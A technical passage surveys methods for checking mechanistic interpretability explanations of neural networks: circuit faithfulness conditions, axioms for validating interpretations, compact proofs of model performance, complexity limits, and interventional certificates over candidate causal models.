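| Components kept | Output with the others at zero | Output with the others patched from z |
|---|---|---|
| v3 | x | z − z + x = x |
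| v1 and v3 | 2x | x − z + x = 2x − z |
| v1, v2 and v3 | x | x |

The circuit with only v3 works because the two missing neurons cancel. Adding v1 breaks the cancellation. A search that removes one component at a time keeps all three neurons, even though v3 would be enough, because removing any single neuron changes the output.

Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components can't break faithfulness under three conditions:

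1. The circuit must be faithful for every input in a region Z combined with every patch from a region Z′.
2. Z′ must contain Z.
3. Values from different inputs must combine freely. If some components take their values from one input in Z′ and others take theirs from another, some input in Z′ must produce the whole mixture.

When a component joins the circuit, its value comes from the current input instead of from a patch. Under these conditions, a patch could already have supplied that value together with the values of the other components outside the circuit. The larger circuit is therefore tested only on combinations of values that the smaller one has already passed. In the example, the third condition fails because no input gives v1 and v2 different values. If patches could set them independently, the circuit with only v3 would already have failed.

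Real networks will hardly ever meet the third condition, which requires that mixing normal states always gives another normal state. Grant and colleagues showed that this is very restrictive, and it is even more so across layers. If a second-layer neuron depends only on the first layer, then taking the first layer's values from one input determines the neuron's value too. Taking the neuron's value from a different input gives a normal state only if the two values match, and they always match only if the neuron never changes. When the components are all the neurons of a layered network, as on MNIST, the condition therefore fails if any neuron after the first layer responds to the input.

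The certificates for individual circuits still hold, because the verifier checks each circuit directly. But the theorem no longer guarantees that no group of components can be removed from the circuit the search finds.

### Checking an explanation piece by piece

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also check an explanation's intermediate steps. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of pieces. After each piece, a map α translates the network's activations into the explanation's symbols, and a map γ translates symbols back into activations. Four axioms must each hold on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

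1. *Prefix equivalence*: if we run the network up to some piece and translate its state, we get what the explanation has computed by then.
2. *Component equivalence*: if we translate the network's state before a piece and apply the explanation's version of that piece, we get the translated state after it.
3. *Prefix replaceability*: if the explanation computes everything up to some piece and the network finishes from the translated result, the output stays the same.
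4. *Component replaceability*: if the explanation replaces only one piece, the output stays the same.

If s is the network's state before piece i, and t_i and h_i are the network's and the explanation's versions of the piece, component equivalence is

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(t_i(s)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(s))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

Checking pieces separately is not enough because their errors can add up. If each of 20 pieces is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on every input.

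Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer that predicts whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x0 or not x1", and up to five variables. The model is right 99.76% of the time. According to their explanation, the first layer parses the clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer evaluate the formula under the 32 possible assignments, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

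The first part of the explanation matched on every test formula when the order of the two terms in a clause was ignored. Two descriptions of the neurons were compared. In the simple one, a neuron is active if the formula is true under any assignment on that neuron's list. The more detailed one uses a decision tree, which can also represent assignments that make the neuron less active. The table gives upper limits on the error rates, with 95% confidence.

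| Description of the neurons | Wrong about which neurons are active | Changes the answer when substituted |
|---|---|---|
| List of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision tree | 18.2% | 1.3% |

Although the simple description predicts the neurons less accurately, a test of outputs alone would favour it because it preserves the answer better. The results of both substitutions also depend on how γ translates a description back into neuron values. Palumbo and colleagues had to give active neurons a value of 2, above the threshold of 0.5 that α uses. Without this boost, the limits on the share of answers changed rose to 13.5% and 24.9%.

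The choice of α matters just as much. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a published explanation of a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113 using sines and cosines. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded one step's values to one decimal place, it failed on every input.

These error rates are statistical estimates, but a proof would be possible for a small enough task. Addition modulo 113, for example, has only 12,769 possible input pairs, so one could check them all.

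Palumbo and colleagues point out that interchange intervention accuracy never directly compares the internal states. Their first two axioms do, but the four axioms don't replace swap tests, because they check only substitutions that should leave the output unchanged. In the network with u, w and v, the explanation "copy x, then output it" exactly satisfies all four axioms if α reads u and γ writes to both u and w, but it gives the wrong prediction when someone changes u alone.

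### Compact proofs

An earlier approach used explanations of how a network works to shorten proofs that it does its task well. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. The most direct proof is to run a network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. This gives its exact accuracy, which was 99.92% on average across the 151 networks, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

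Each network's only attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Gross and colleagues used this structure to prove that a network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers. Because the order of the numbers hardly matters, they could assume the worst order each time without lowering the guaranteed accuracy much. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that rely on more of the explanation take as few as 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guarantees only 70.2%.

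The guarantee gets weaker because the proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose two contributions to the correct logit are 0 and 5 on half the inputs, and 5 and 0 on the rest. Their sum is always 5, but a proof that bounds each one separately can guarantee only that it is at least 0. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the four matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem will be worse in deeper networks.

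Some of their results suggest that, among proofs of the same length, those based on more faithful explanations give better guarantees, so compact proofs can be used to grade explanations. But the proofs only show that the network's output equals the true maximum on at least a certain share of inputs, which is a partial form of equal outputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) counts an explanation as mechanistic only if it identifies a step-by-step causal chain. The brute-force proof gives the best guarantee but identifies no such chain. Wu, Jaburi, Gross and colleagues continued this line of work in 2025 with verified explanations of networks trained on group operations, such as combining two permutations into one.

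### Limits from complexity theory

Faster computers alone may not make such proofs practical for large networks. Hadad and colleagues say that explanations with formal guarantees are often computationally intractable, and their evidence includes work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) on the complexity of circuit discovery. Adolfi and colleagues also describe a goal that takes less computation, the quasi-minimal circuit, which has at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful. A binary search finds one by removing half the components in a fixed order, then removing more if the circuit is still faithful and fewer if it is not.

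Finding a quasi-minimal circuit in a network with 72 components takes at most 7 checks. Trying to remove each component once takes 72 checks, and repeating this until no single removal works can take 2,628. However, a quasi-minimal circuit may still contain many useless components, and each check may also be hard by itself.

Interventions add a further difficulty, even in very simple causal models. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, describe two models that differ only when someone changes r variables at once, where r can be any number. Every variable is 0 or 1. The variables X₁ to X_r don't depend on one another, and the last variable is

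$$Y = X_1 \lor X_2 \lor \dots \lor X_r \lor U$$

so Y is 1 if any of the X's or the hidden background value U is 1. The researcher has observed a single state, in which every X and Y are 1. The two models have the same rules, but U is 0 in one and 1 in the other. As long as any X is 1, Y is 1 in both models. Only an intervention that sets all r of the X's to 0 reveals the difference.

A researcher who never changes more than r − 1 variables at a time would never find the difference. Random testing doesn't help much either. If r is 20 and each test sets each X to 0 with probability one half, only about one test in a million reveals the difference.

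The theorem shows that such pairs exist among Boolean models with one observed state and an unknown background value, U. It doesn't show that trained networks differ from their simplifications in this way, and a single reliable measurement of U would settle the question without any intervention. Still, backup heads in language models mask damage to other components until the backups are disabled too, so differences that appear only when several components change together are a realistic concern.

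Khanzadeh and colleagues also study how hard it is to find an intervention that distinguishes two known Boolean models in which each variable depends on at most two others. Deciding whether such an intervention exists within a given cost is NP-complete, even if the researcher can set only the variables that depend on no others and observes a single output. If one model computes a logical formula and the other always outputs 0, an intervention distinguishes them only when it makes the formula true. Deciding whether any values make a formula true is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

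The problem is easier if no intervention may change more than a fixed number of variables, because the time needed to try them all then grows only polynomially with the size of the model. For 100 variables, trying all changes to at most two of them takes around 4 million evaluations of a variable's rule, while allowing five takes around 30 trillion. Deciding whether any difference exists is also easy if every variable can be set and each variable's rule has few inputs, because the researcher can then compare the two models' rules variable by variable. That favours checking explanations in small pieces, but a single neuron in a language model may have thousands of inputs.

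### Certificates for a list of candidates

Researchers can avoid part of this search if they already have a set of candidate models. Khanzadeh and colleagues' method finds an intervention for which the candidates' predictions differ, performs it on the real system, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining candidates make the same prediction for every permitted intervention within a chosen resource limit. If one of the original candidates was correct, this proves that all the remaining ones match the real system on those interventions, including any that nobody has performed.

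Khanzadeh and colleagues tested it on small networks that take three handwritten digits as input. The first digit selects one of the other two, and the network reports whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the images that the researcher observes, high digits are reddish and low ones greenish, so a network might be using either shape or colour. The candidates describe how the network processes each digit. Each digit has its own subnetwork that ends in a single unit, so the alignment between the network and the candidates is known from the start.

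The method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image when the interventions were edits to the image, such as recolouring a digit. Its certificates guarantee the output probability to within 0.05. Khanzadeh and colleagues checked these certificates against every permitted intervention, and the guarantee held in all 1,728 runs in which a correct candidate was available.

The next experiment used networks with a bypass. Each network had a unit that appeared to represent the first digit, but the network used a separate pathway to choose between the other two digits. Changing the unit therefore had no effect, although every candidate predicted that it would. The method looks only for disagreements between candidates, so it isn't designed to test a prediction they all share. With a cost limit of 1, 97% of runs ended with a false certificate when the method could set this unit as well as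 edit the image.

Twenty more random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates. A version of the method that chose all its interventions at random, regardless of where the candidates disagreed, detected that none of the candidates was right in 97% of runs.
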